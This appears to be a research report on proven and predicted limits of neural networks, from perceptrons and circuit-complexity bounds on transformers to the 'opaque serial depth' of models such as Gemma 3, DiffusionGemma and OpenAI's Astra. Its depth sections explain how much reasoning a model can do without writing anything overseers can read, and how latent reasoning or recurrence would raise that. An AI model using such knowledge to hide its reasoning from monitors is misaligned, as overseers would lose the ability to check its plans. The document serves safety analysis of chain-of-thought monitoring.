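A network's size limits how much it can store, and its design limits what it can compute. Mathematicians have been proving limits on what networks can compute since the 1960s. Each theorem covers every possible setting of the weights, and therefore every method of training them. If one applied to a planned model, the developer would have an upper bound on its capability with no forecasting error. The theorems proved so far mostly concern simpler machines than a developer plans to build, or much longer inputs than anyone will give the model.

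### Perceptrons

The most famous early results are in *Perceptrons*, a book that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published in 1969. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*, and otherwise 0. One such unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

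- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The two middle conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so w₁ + w₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last condition.

An extra layer removes the problem. One unit can check whether at least one input is 1, another can check whether both are, and a final unit can subtract the second result from the first.

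The book's main theorems concern a machine in which many detectors each respond to a few points of an image, and a final unit checks whether a weighted sum of their outputs exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute parity, meaning whether the number of black points is odd, only if at least one detector takes input from the whole image. Suppose each detector takes input from at most *k* of the *n* points. Because parity does not depend on which points are black, one can average the machine over all rearrangements of the points, which turns the sum into a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of black points. To give the right answer, this polynomial must cross the threshold each time that number rises by one, *n* times in all, but a polynomial of degree *k* can cross it at most *k* times, so *k* must equal *n*. Minsky and Papert also proved that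 to tell whether the black points form one connected figure, some detector must take input from more and more points as the image grows.

These proofs are correct, but many people drew the much broader conclusion that neural networks in general were a dead end. Minsky and Papert encouraged this view. In a 1971 report to funders, they admitted that almost nothing was known about networks with an additional layer of perceptron units, yet said they believed these could do little more than networks without it. In the 1988 edition, they predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, which developers now use to train language models, would fail to scale up.

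By then David Rumelhart and his colleagues had found a network that computes parity for any fixed number of inputs. Chiang and Cholak (2022) explain how it works in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. The first unit fires if at least one input is 1, the next if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. Rumelhart's team also showed that a network with random starting weights can learn to do this. The result contradicts the pessimism but not the theorem in *Perceptrons*, because every unit in the first layer receives all the inputs.

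### Circuits and parity in transformers

Theorists now study transformers by comparing them with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what these comparisons have established. The most important class of problems is TC⁰. A problem belongs to it if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow with the input length *n*, but no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as n² or n³. The gates can be "and", "or", "not" or "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Rumelhart's network is essentially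 a circuit of this kind, so parity is in TC⁰.

A transformer also has a fixed number of layers. In each one, an operation called attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) examines whether this is enough to compute parity, starting with hard attention, a simplified version in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that fixing a small share of the input bits can draw so much attention to them that the output depends on only a handful of the others, however long the input is. Flipping one of the ignored bits then changes the parity but not the network's output, so the network cannot compute parity correctly for all long inputs.

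Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads over all positions, and Hahn proved a weaker result for them. Changing one symbol in an input of length *n* changes the network's final internal state by at most a constant divided by *n*. The margin by which the network can get parity right therefore shrinks as the input gets longer, but it could still be right every time. Hahn noted that proving a result as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

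Chiang and Cholak then showed that a soft-attention transformer can be right every time. They built one by hand with only two layers. The first layer averages the bits to get *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of ones. The network uses this to mark position *k* in the string, and the second layer checks whether that position is even or odd. It made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits. Layer normalisation, which is a standard way to rescale a network's internal values, can also make it confident, although the version in ordinary software does this less well on long inputs.

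However, when Chiang and Cholak tried to *train* a transformer to compute parity, it never learned. Even a tiny change to one weight in their hand-built network spoiled the solution, so training would have trouble finding it. These failures cover only the training methods they tried, whereas a proof that no setting of the weights works would cover every method, including future ones. The difference is easy to miss. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) cites Hahn as proof that transformers cannot compute parity "regardless of scale", four years after Chiang and Cholak published one that does.

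### What a single pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit that also covers soft attention. They assumed that the number of bits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is a mild assumption because real models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32. A circuit of fixed depth can then imitate each layer, and because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a circuit of fixed depth can also imitate the whole model. Any problem that a transformer can solve in a single pass of the text through its layers must therefore be in TC⁰.

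A model can't solve problems outside TC⁰ in a single pass, however well the developer trains it. These problems probably include solving systems of linear equations, planning a sequence of actions, and deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, but nobody has proved that they are outside TC⁰. Solving linear equations is one of the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. If it were in TC⁰, everything else in P would be too. Theorists believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, but as of August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open.

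Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design that is as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. This would be useful for a bounding calculation, because developers need parallel designs to train large models and so could not easily avoid these limits by replacing the transformer. But the theorem only concerns exact solutions to sufficiently long inputs, and it does not apply to a model that reads its own earlier output, as today's language models do whenever they write more than one token.

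### How writing intermediate steps escapes the limit

A model can compute parity, for example, by going through a string of bits and writing "odd" or "even" after each bit to record whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Each new word depends only on the previous word and the next bit, so writing it is easy however long the string is. Each pass is shallow, but after *n* passes the model has carried out a calculation *n* steps deep.

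Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, extended this idea to everything a computer can do. They used a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. A transformer can imitate it by writing one token per step. Each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer does the following:

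1. It adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on the tape.
2. It looks back for the last time the machine was at that position.
3. It retrieves the symbol that the machine wrote there.
4. It applies the machine's rules to this symbol and writes down the result.

A fixed number of layers is enough for all four operations, so the transformer's power depends on how many tokens it may write.

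| Intermediate steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a very small working memory |
| About *n* | Parity, and every other problem that a Turing machine solves in about *n* steps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row is exact because a computer can also imitate a transformer. Imitating one that writes *t* tokens takes roughly n² + t² steps. If *t* is at most a fixed power of *n*, so is the number of steps, and the transformer cannot solve any problem outside P.

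The proof shows that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training will find them. The number of tokens needed can also be impractical. A problem that takes n² steps would need a million tokens for an input of only 1,000. Still, when a model writes out its reasoning, its limit depends on inference compute, which users choose later, whereas the limit for a single pass follows from the network design, which the developer chooses before training.

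A model can also overcome the limits of a fixed number of layers without writing out intermediate steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyses designs that feed the network's internal state back through the same layers several times. If the network is wide enough, each round can work out all the gates at one level of a circuit, whereas a model that writes its steps works out one gate at a time. A circuit with a million gates in 20 levels would take about 20 rounds with the first method and about a million tokens with the second. A bound that assumes a fixed number of layers per token would therefore fail if the developer switched to such a design.

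### Whether the theorems apply at real sizes

The limit to TC⁰ excludes particular problems only if an unproved conjecture is true. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit that doesn't depend on a conjecture. Its task resembles following a chain of references through several tables, where the entry found in each table determines which entry to look up in the next. The tables appear in reverse order, and a language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. So when the model processes the table it will need last, the information that determines which entry it needs hasn't appeared yet.

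With *L* tables and *L* layers, the transformer must fail whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here *H* is the number of attention heads (separate attention operations) in each layer, *d* is the number of values each head handles, *p* is the number of bits per value and *n* is the length of the input. The product *Hdp* measures how much information a position can collect in one layer. The limit is sensitive to small changes in the design. A very small transformer can do the task if it has one more layer, and a one-layer transformer can do it if it writes down *L* intermediate answers.

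To find the shortest input for which the theorem guarantees failure, one can solve the inequality for *n*:

n = (Hdp)^(2^(4L))

Kurtulush calculated how long an input must be for the theorem to apply to several open models. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 heads of 128 values, at 16 bits per value, so *Hdp* is 57,344. The input must be at least about 10^(10^34.4) tokens long, a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, the figure is 10^(10^77.8). Even for a single layer as wide as those of Qwen-2.5-7B, the formula gives 57,344¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁶ tokens, while the longest inputs that leading models accept are millions of tokens long.

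The theorem does not establish whether models succeed or fail on shorter inputs. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a similar result for a single layer, but only when the tables have more entries than the layer has parameters. The paper notes that real transformers already struggle with much smaller problems of this kind.

Kurtulush's experiments support this. He gave three open models five standard tests, once with room for only a short answer and once with room for a chain of thought. Writing out the steps raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, but by less than 5 on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. The gain was larger on problems with more steps. In one of the maths sets, written reasoning raised the larger Qwen model's score from 45.5% to 88.3% on the simplest problems and from 15.4% to 82.7% on the most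 complicated. The benefit was about as large on GSM-Symbolic, an existing version of the other maths set with different names and numbers, so memorised answers do not explain it.

These are useful measurements of how much three particular models can do without writing, but they do not turn the theorem into a practical bound. A chain of thought also gives a model more computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two effects. He labels the maths tests "P-complete", the term for the hardest problems in P. But complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, so no fixed list of school problems can be P-complete.

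### An argument from the number of operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, tried to derive a more practical limit by counting operations. They write that a model takes about N² · d operations to process *N* tokens, where *d* is the number of values that represent each token. The count does not depend on the tokens' content. A Llama model with about 3 billion weights always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on an input of 17 tokens, whether the question was about renewable energy or algebra. They argue that a language model, or an agent built on one, cannot correctly do a task that requires more than N² · d operations, and that a second agent cannot reliably check the first one's work if checking also exceeds that limit.

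The principle is sound for a single pass, since no machine can complete a calculation that needs more steps than it performs. But the formula seriously underestimates the number of operations in a pass. For the Llama model, *d* is 3,072, so N² · d is less than a million, which is less than 1/100,000 of the measured number. Most of the operations come from multiplying by the weights, which takes about two operations per weight per token.

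Several of the examples also confuse the number of steps one method takes with the number the task requires. The number of strings of length *k* that can be made from *n* tokens is nᵏ, which takes a few multiplications to compute, but Sikka and Sikka say that a model cannot find it because listing all the strings takes about nᵏ steps. Another of their examples is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. The prompt must contain all 2n² entries, so *N* is at least 2n² and N² · d is at least 4n⁴ · d. By their own formula, a single pass therefore has more than enough operations to multiply the matrices.

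"Hallucination Stations" states in its main theorem that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher. The proof cites a classic result that some problems need more computing time than others. This result implies that some tasks need more computation than a single pass can do, but it doesn't imply that this is true of every task people solve with an n³ method.

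Long reasoning weakens the argument further. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the limit, because each pass still has the same restricted power. But as the Turing machine construction shows, each pass only has to complete one small step. Any task that takes n³ steps is in P, so a transformer with suitable weights can do it if it is allowed to write enough tokens. Their other reason, that a model's token budget may be far too small, is more convincing. They cite work by Apple researchers on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. Solving it with *k* discs takes 2ᵏ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need more than a million.

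Tools often remove this obstacle as well, since a program of a few lines can print all the moves. Sikka and Sikka say, for example, that agents cannot confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every alternative would mean checking about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. But a standard algorithm finds the shortest route through n cities in roughly n² · 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is about 400 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can manage. An agent that can write and run code does not have to carry out those steps in its own network. Sikka and Sikka limit their claim to individual language models and accept that combined systems can do more. Since developers routinely connect models to software, a safety argument has to cover the combined system.

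### Worst cases and harmful tasks

Even a theorem that applied at realistic sizes might not rule out a dangerous capability, because most of these results concern the worst case. They show that every model of a certain kind fails on at least one input. To rule out a harm, a developer has to show that the planned model fails on every input that would lead to it.

In an extreme example, Mohsin and colleagues prove that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is a set of questions and correct answers on which every model makes a mistake. They number the models and the questions, then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the same-numbered model's answer. No amount of training avoids this, but the result doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities, because it would also hold for a list of models that could all design a pathogen.

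Planning is a more realistic case. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies, if the usual conjecture holds, that no single pass can solve every planning problem. But someone planning an attack needs to solve only one, which may be easy, and any workable plan will do. Similarly, Mohsin and colleagues point out that no program can decide for every piece of code whether it will eventually stop running, so perfect analysis of software is impossible. But a hacker needs only one exploitable flaw in one program, and can try another program if the first search fails.

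Harmful tasks also tend to involve inputs of limited length, such as a laboratory protocol or a file of code. Hahn notes that for any maximum input length, one can construct a transformer that computes parity perfectly on all shorter inputs, provided its size or weights may grow with that maximum. A theorem about what happens as inputs grow without limit therefore cannot rule out success on the inputs an attacker would use.

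Breaking encryption is a partial exception. An attacker who wants to read a particular message cannot choose an easier one, and the sender's software picks the key at random to make the problem hard. But nobody has proved that such problems are hard for computers in general. With such a proof, the developer could rule out this harm without studying the network.

The limit on a single pass may be more useful for monitoring a model than for showing that it is harmless. If a dangerous plan takes more consecutive steps than the model can carry out internally, the model has to write some of them down, and a person or another program may be able to read them. A developer relying on this would need to know how many steps a particular design can carry out without writing any down, and the theorems about ever longer inputs do not give that number.

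## Computing the depth of unwritten reasoning from the design

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind show how to calculate a limit on the number of consecutive steps a language model can carry out before it has to write something down. They call this limit opaque serial depth and define it as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no intermediate result people can read. An ordinary language model's readable results are its tokens, so this depth limits how much step-by-step work can go into choosing one token. The calculation needs only the network design and a decision about which results are readable.

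### How the count works

Depth counts only consecutive steps, as it does in the circuits that theorists compare with transformers. To add eight numbers two at a time, a machine can form four sums at once, then two, then one. That takes seven additions but only three consecutive steps. Adding *n* numbers this way takes log₂ *n* consecutive steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a network as a circuit whose gates work on numbers of a fixed precision. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. A network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same outputs. They prefer this to counting layers because it is often unclear what counts as a layer in a new design. They also exclude extremely large circuits, since a table listing the output for every possible input would be very shallow.

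Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the same outputs gives an upper limit on the depth, and the network itself is one. A clumsy choice of circuit makes the figure too high, which is the safe direction for a bound. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Mark the points in the computation that people can read.
2. From each of these points, trace back through every operation that feeds into it, stopping at any earlier readable point.
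3. Count one step for each gate, and log₂ *n* steps for an operation that combines *n* numbers.
4. Take the longest path.

Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

- The first hidden layer needs one step to multiply and one to replace negative totals, which makes 2.
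- The second needs one step to multiply, two to add four products and one to replace negative totals, which makes 4.
- The output needs one step to multiply and two to add, which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 24 multiplications.

### The depth of Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The smallest they worked through has a billion weights and 26 layers. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back over only 512 tokens, and in the other four it covers the whole text. A layer that covers *T* tokens has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ *T*, so each of the 22 has a depth of 169. Reading in a token and choosing the next one add another 48 steps:

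22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log₂ *T* is 15 and the depth is 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because most of the extra weights work in parallel. Longer texts add little depth. Doubling the length adds just eight steps for the smallest model.

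The team also published a program that does the calculation in seconds from a model's code, without trained weights. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

Comparisons between designs need care. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that such designs are probably shallower. But that model had only 28 layers, and they measured it on texts of 512 tokens. Engels, McDougall and colleagues later ran the program on the Gemma 4 family in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). It gave a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights and 13,750 for the ordinary model with 31 billion. Both figures are upper limits, so part of the gap may come from steps that a better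 circuit would avoid.

### Designs that can reason without writing

In a transformer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but each move also takes it up a layer. Information from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. A path that doesn't pass through a written token therefore crosses each layer at most once. Other designs remove this restriction, and the depth of unwritten reasoning grows much faster in them. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the number of values that represent each token and *K* the number of reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

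| Design | How the depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D |
| Transformer that reasons in internal states | K · L · (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory of internal states | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next within the same layer. With 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, the longest path could cross up to 32,794 blocks instead of 26.

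In continuous latent reasoning, a model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. If a model like Gemma 3 1B did this 1,000 times, the depth of its unwritten reasoning would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million, assuming that nobody can read the internal states.

A lasting memory can remove the limit altogether if it stores the model's internal states rather than readable text, which adds no depth. If the model can read those states, work on them and store the results, each item may build on earlier ones from any number of past conversations. One could still derive a limit from the total number of times the model runs, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it would usually be too high to be reassuring.

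### DiffusionGemma's two depths

DiffusionGemma, an experimental text model from Google DeepMind, shows how much the result depends on what counts as readable. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 48 times. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with a list of numbers for every position that blends the candidate tokens.

Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016 if people cannot read these blends, because the longest path then runs through all 48 revisions. That is 28.6 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If the blends are readable, the path ends after one revision and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure is typically about three times too large.

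To test whether the blends are readable, the researchers kept only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The model's scores on maths, programming and science tests did not fall. They then looked at these tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% matched or resembled a token within ten places of the same position in the final text.

This is good evidence for the lower figure, but it comes from a trained model. Before training, a cautious developer would have had to use 608,016. Engels and colleagues also warn that different training, such as a large amount of reinforcement learning, could make such blends much harder to read.

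### A rule that works before training

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a stricter rule that doesn't depend on tests of the finished model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count an output as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, computer code or images.
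- The developer has not added outputs without a meaning from pretraining, such as invented tokens or blends of several tokens.
- The developer has not changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal states.

A developer can check these conditions from the network design, the training recipe and the deployment plan. The plan determines, for example, how many times the model may repeat its layers and whether it keeps a memory of internal states. Normal fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do not change the result, even if they turn the chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood accepts this insensitivity to readability as a drawback, because nobody can know before training how clearly a model will write. DiffusionGemma counts as a deep model under Redwood's rule because the blends are not ordinary tokens.

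Sheffield and colleagues also define a gate more broadly, as any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, so several operations can fit into a single gate. With this and other reductions, they put the depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of Google's figure for the same network. They recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way.

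For an ordinary transformer, their measure is roughly

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A planned model with 100 layers, 16,384 values per token and a maximum length of about a million tokens would have a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the number of values per token would add only 400, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

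No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure. Depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If that number grows as the square root of training compute, which is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, depth grows as the eighth root of compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year, doubling about every three and a half years. This is an extrapolated trend, unlike the limit for a particular design, and a company could break the trend with one design change.

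Two recent Chinese models already stand out for their depth. Kimi-K3 is deeper than a standard transformer of its size because it uses a form of recurrence, which Redwood considers somewhat concerning. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's measured depth comes from a repeated rescaling that takes 100 steps and occurs twice in each of 61 layers, for a total of 12,200 steps. Each rescaling handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly support any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition of depth.

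### OpenAI's Astra

Depth became a public issue in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra. According to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model repeats its layers before it produces a token. Repeating all the layers *k* times multiplies the depth by *k*. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki wrote that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

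That rules out the enormous depths of latent reasoning, but outsiders cannot check the figure because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models, an increase that would take years at the usual rate.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Redwood's co-authors, also objected that the number of repetitions may be a setting that OpenAI keeps low for now and could easily raise. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from that month, discusses this objection. One precedent is Huginn, a small research model that was trained with an average of 32 repetitions but could make use of 64. However, the largest looped model in the post's survey of published research uses only two, so it is unclear whether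 high numbers are practical at scale. If the number of repetitions is adjustable, the calculation gives a firm limit only when something prevents people from raising it, and nothing does when the weights are public.

### What a limit on depth excludes

If the tokens are the only readable points, Gemma 3 1B can perform at most 4,490 consecutive steps of a calculation while choosing a single token, so a longer calculation has to pass through written tokens. This limit holds for every setting of the model's weights, so fine-tuning and clever prompts cannot raise it, although they undermine most bounds based on compute or data.

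To apply this to a harmful plan, a developer would need to know the minimum number of consecutive steps it requires. This minimum is hard to establish, because a task that looks sequential may not be. Parity, for example, seems to take one step per bit, but a circuit can find the parity of a 1,024-bit string in ten steps by comparing the bits in pairs, then comparing the results in pairs, and so on. A model may also have memorised the result of a long calculation during training, or learned a shortcut. Theorists believe some kinds of planning cannot be shortened in this way, but they have not proved it.

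Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has asked experts in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. So far they agree that a limit on depth has to be very low to be of much use. Existing models may already be too deep, since a model can do a great deal of computation in a few thousand consecutive steps when each step includes a vast amount of parallel work.

How much reasoning a proposed threshold allows also depends on how one counts operations. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, suggested that an AI still reasons mainly in text if no unread path exceeds 100,000 operations. He put one pass through GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so the threshold would allow 250 passes. GPT-3 has 96 layers, 12,288 values per token and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, which gives a depth of about 8,100 under Redwood's formula. The threshold would then allow only 12 passes.

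Models can also achieve more within the same depth. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining is making OpenAI's models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. The post on Astra cites a rough estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can complete tasks twice as long without written reasoning. If depth grows by a factor of 1.22 a year and the estimate holds, that length would double about every 16 months, even if nobody adopts a new design.

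The limit also does not guarantee that the written tokens explain the calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Both drafts are readable, but neither gives the reason for the change. An ordinary chain of thought usually reveals more, because models learn it from human writing, but it can be misleading or illegible, and the calculated depth would be the same.

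Many harms need no hidden reasoning. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen could write out every step of its reasoning and give the dangerous advice openly, so even a very low depth figure cannot support an inability argument for that harm. The calculation is more relevant to long plans that a model would carry out on its own initiative.

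## Predicted ceilings on machine learning and what became of them

Researchers have predicted limits on machine learning for more than half a century, and many of their predictions are now old enough to check. Most of the famous ones failed. The mathematics was usually correct, but it was linked to real models by a false premise, such as a wrong assumption about the data, how errors occur or how people would use the model.

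### Networks with more weights than data

Classical learning theory warned that a model with too many adjustable weights would memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. One standard result concerns a model that takes *K* bits to describe and that someone has trained on *m* independent examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

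The chance that a given model performs better on its training examples than it does in general by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). There are 2^K models of that length, so the chance that at least one of them does so is at most 2^K · e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to describe. If it learned from 10 million documents, the formula limits the gap between the two error rates to 23.5. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out, and theorists call it vacuous.

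Many people treated the missing guarantee as a prediction of failure. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and his colleagues tested this by training image networks with over a million weights on 50,000 pictures with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, which showed that they could memorise the whole training set. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on new pictures. Two years later Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues found that a model's error on new data often rises, as the classical warning described, until the model is just large enough to fit every training example, but then falls again as the model grows further.

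Newer bounds of this type are informative for large networks because researchers measure how far they can compress a trained model instead of counting its weights. If a million bits can describe the network in the example, the limit on the gap drops from 23.5 to 0.19. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models, covering models with up to about 800 million weights, and found that the bounds improved as the models grew. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, extended the bounds to LLaMA2-70B by counting tokens rather than documents, which makes *m* far larger.

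Even a tight bound of this kind could not rule out a dangerous capability, because it puts an upper limit on a model's error and therefore a lower limit on its ability. The mistake in the classical warning was to infer that the error would be high from the lack of a guarantee that it would be low, and a safety argument could easily repeat that mistake.

### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

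(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 tokens are all correct is 0.00004. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He nevertheless repeated the formula at a seminar in September 2025, where he described the problem on a slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

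Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra and identifies three premises behind it: every token is equally likely to be an error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

Tokens are not equally risky, since a wrong digit can ruin a calculation but a different synonym usually doesn't matter. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens are critical and the rest almost never fail, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.8. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose a formula with separate error rates for critical and ordinary tokens, but they also cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. That would make 90 of the 1,000 tokens critical and lower the chance of success to 0.4. If the share stayed at 9% in longer texts, the chance of success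 would still fall exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token were critical. They suspect that the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text, but they have not fitted their formula to data.

Recovery would change the result more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 10% chance at each token of getting back on track. The probability that it is on track then settles at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or 91%, however long the text gets. Whether models recover this well depends on the task. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested them on arithmetic procedures and found an average difference in accuracy of about 43% between procedures of 5 and 95 steps. Models that gave a wrong first answer almost never corrected it.

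### What researchers measured

LeCun's formula does not fit measured error rates well. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three reasoning models eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists, using 200,000 prompts. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the text until they cross a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an error can push the output. With two such directions it simplifies to

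accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where *c* is the length of the task. The table compares this curve, with *r* set to 0.0001, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Length of task | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

A model that follows the first curve looks almost perfect on short tasks, then gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar drop, with accuracy falling faster than exponentially past a certain length. Raju and Netrapalli's formula matched most of their results but failed completely on one task. Where accuracy drops this sharply, a safety tester who sees a model fail on long tasks may learn little about how well it does on slightly shorter ones.

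Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on long tasks that required neither knowledge nor planning. Each model got a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as it received one word at a time. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes had fallen below 50%. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes of their own, and making the models larger did not help. The independence premise was therefore too optimistic for these models.

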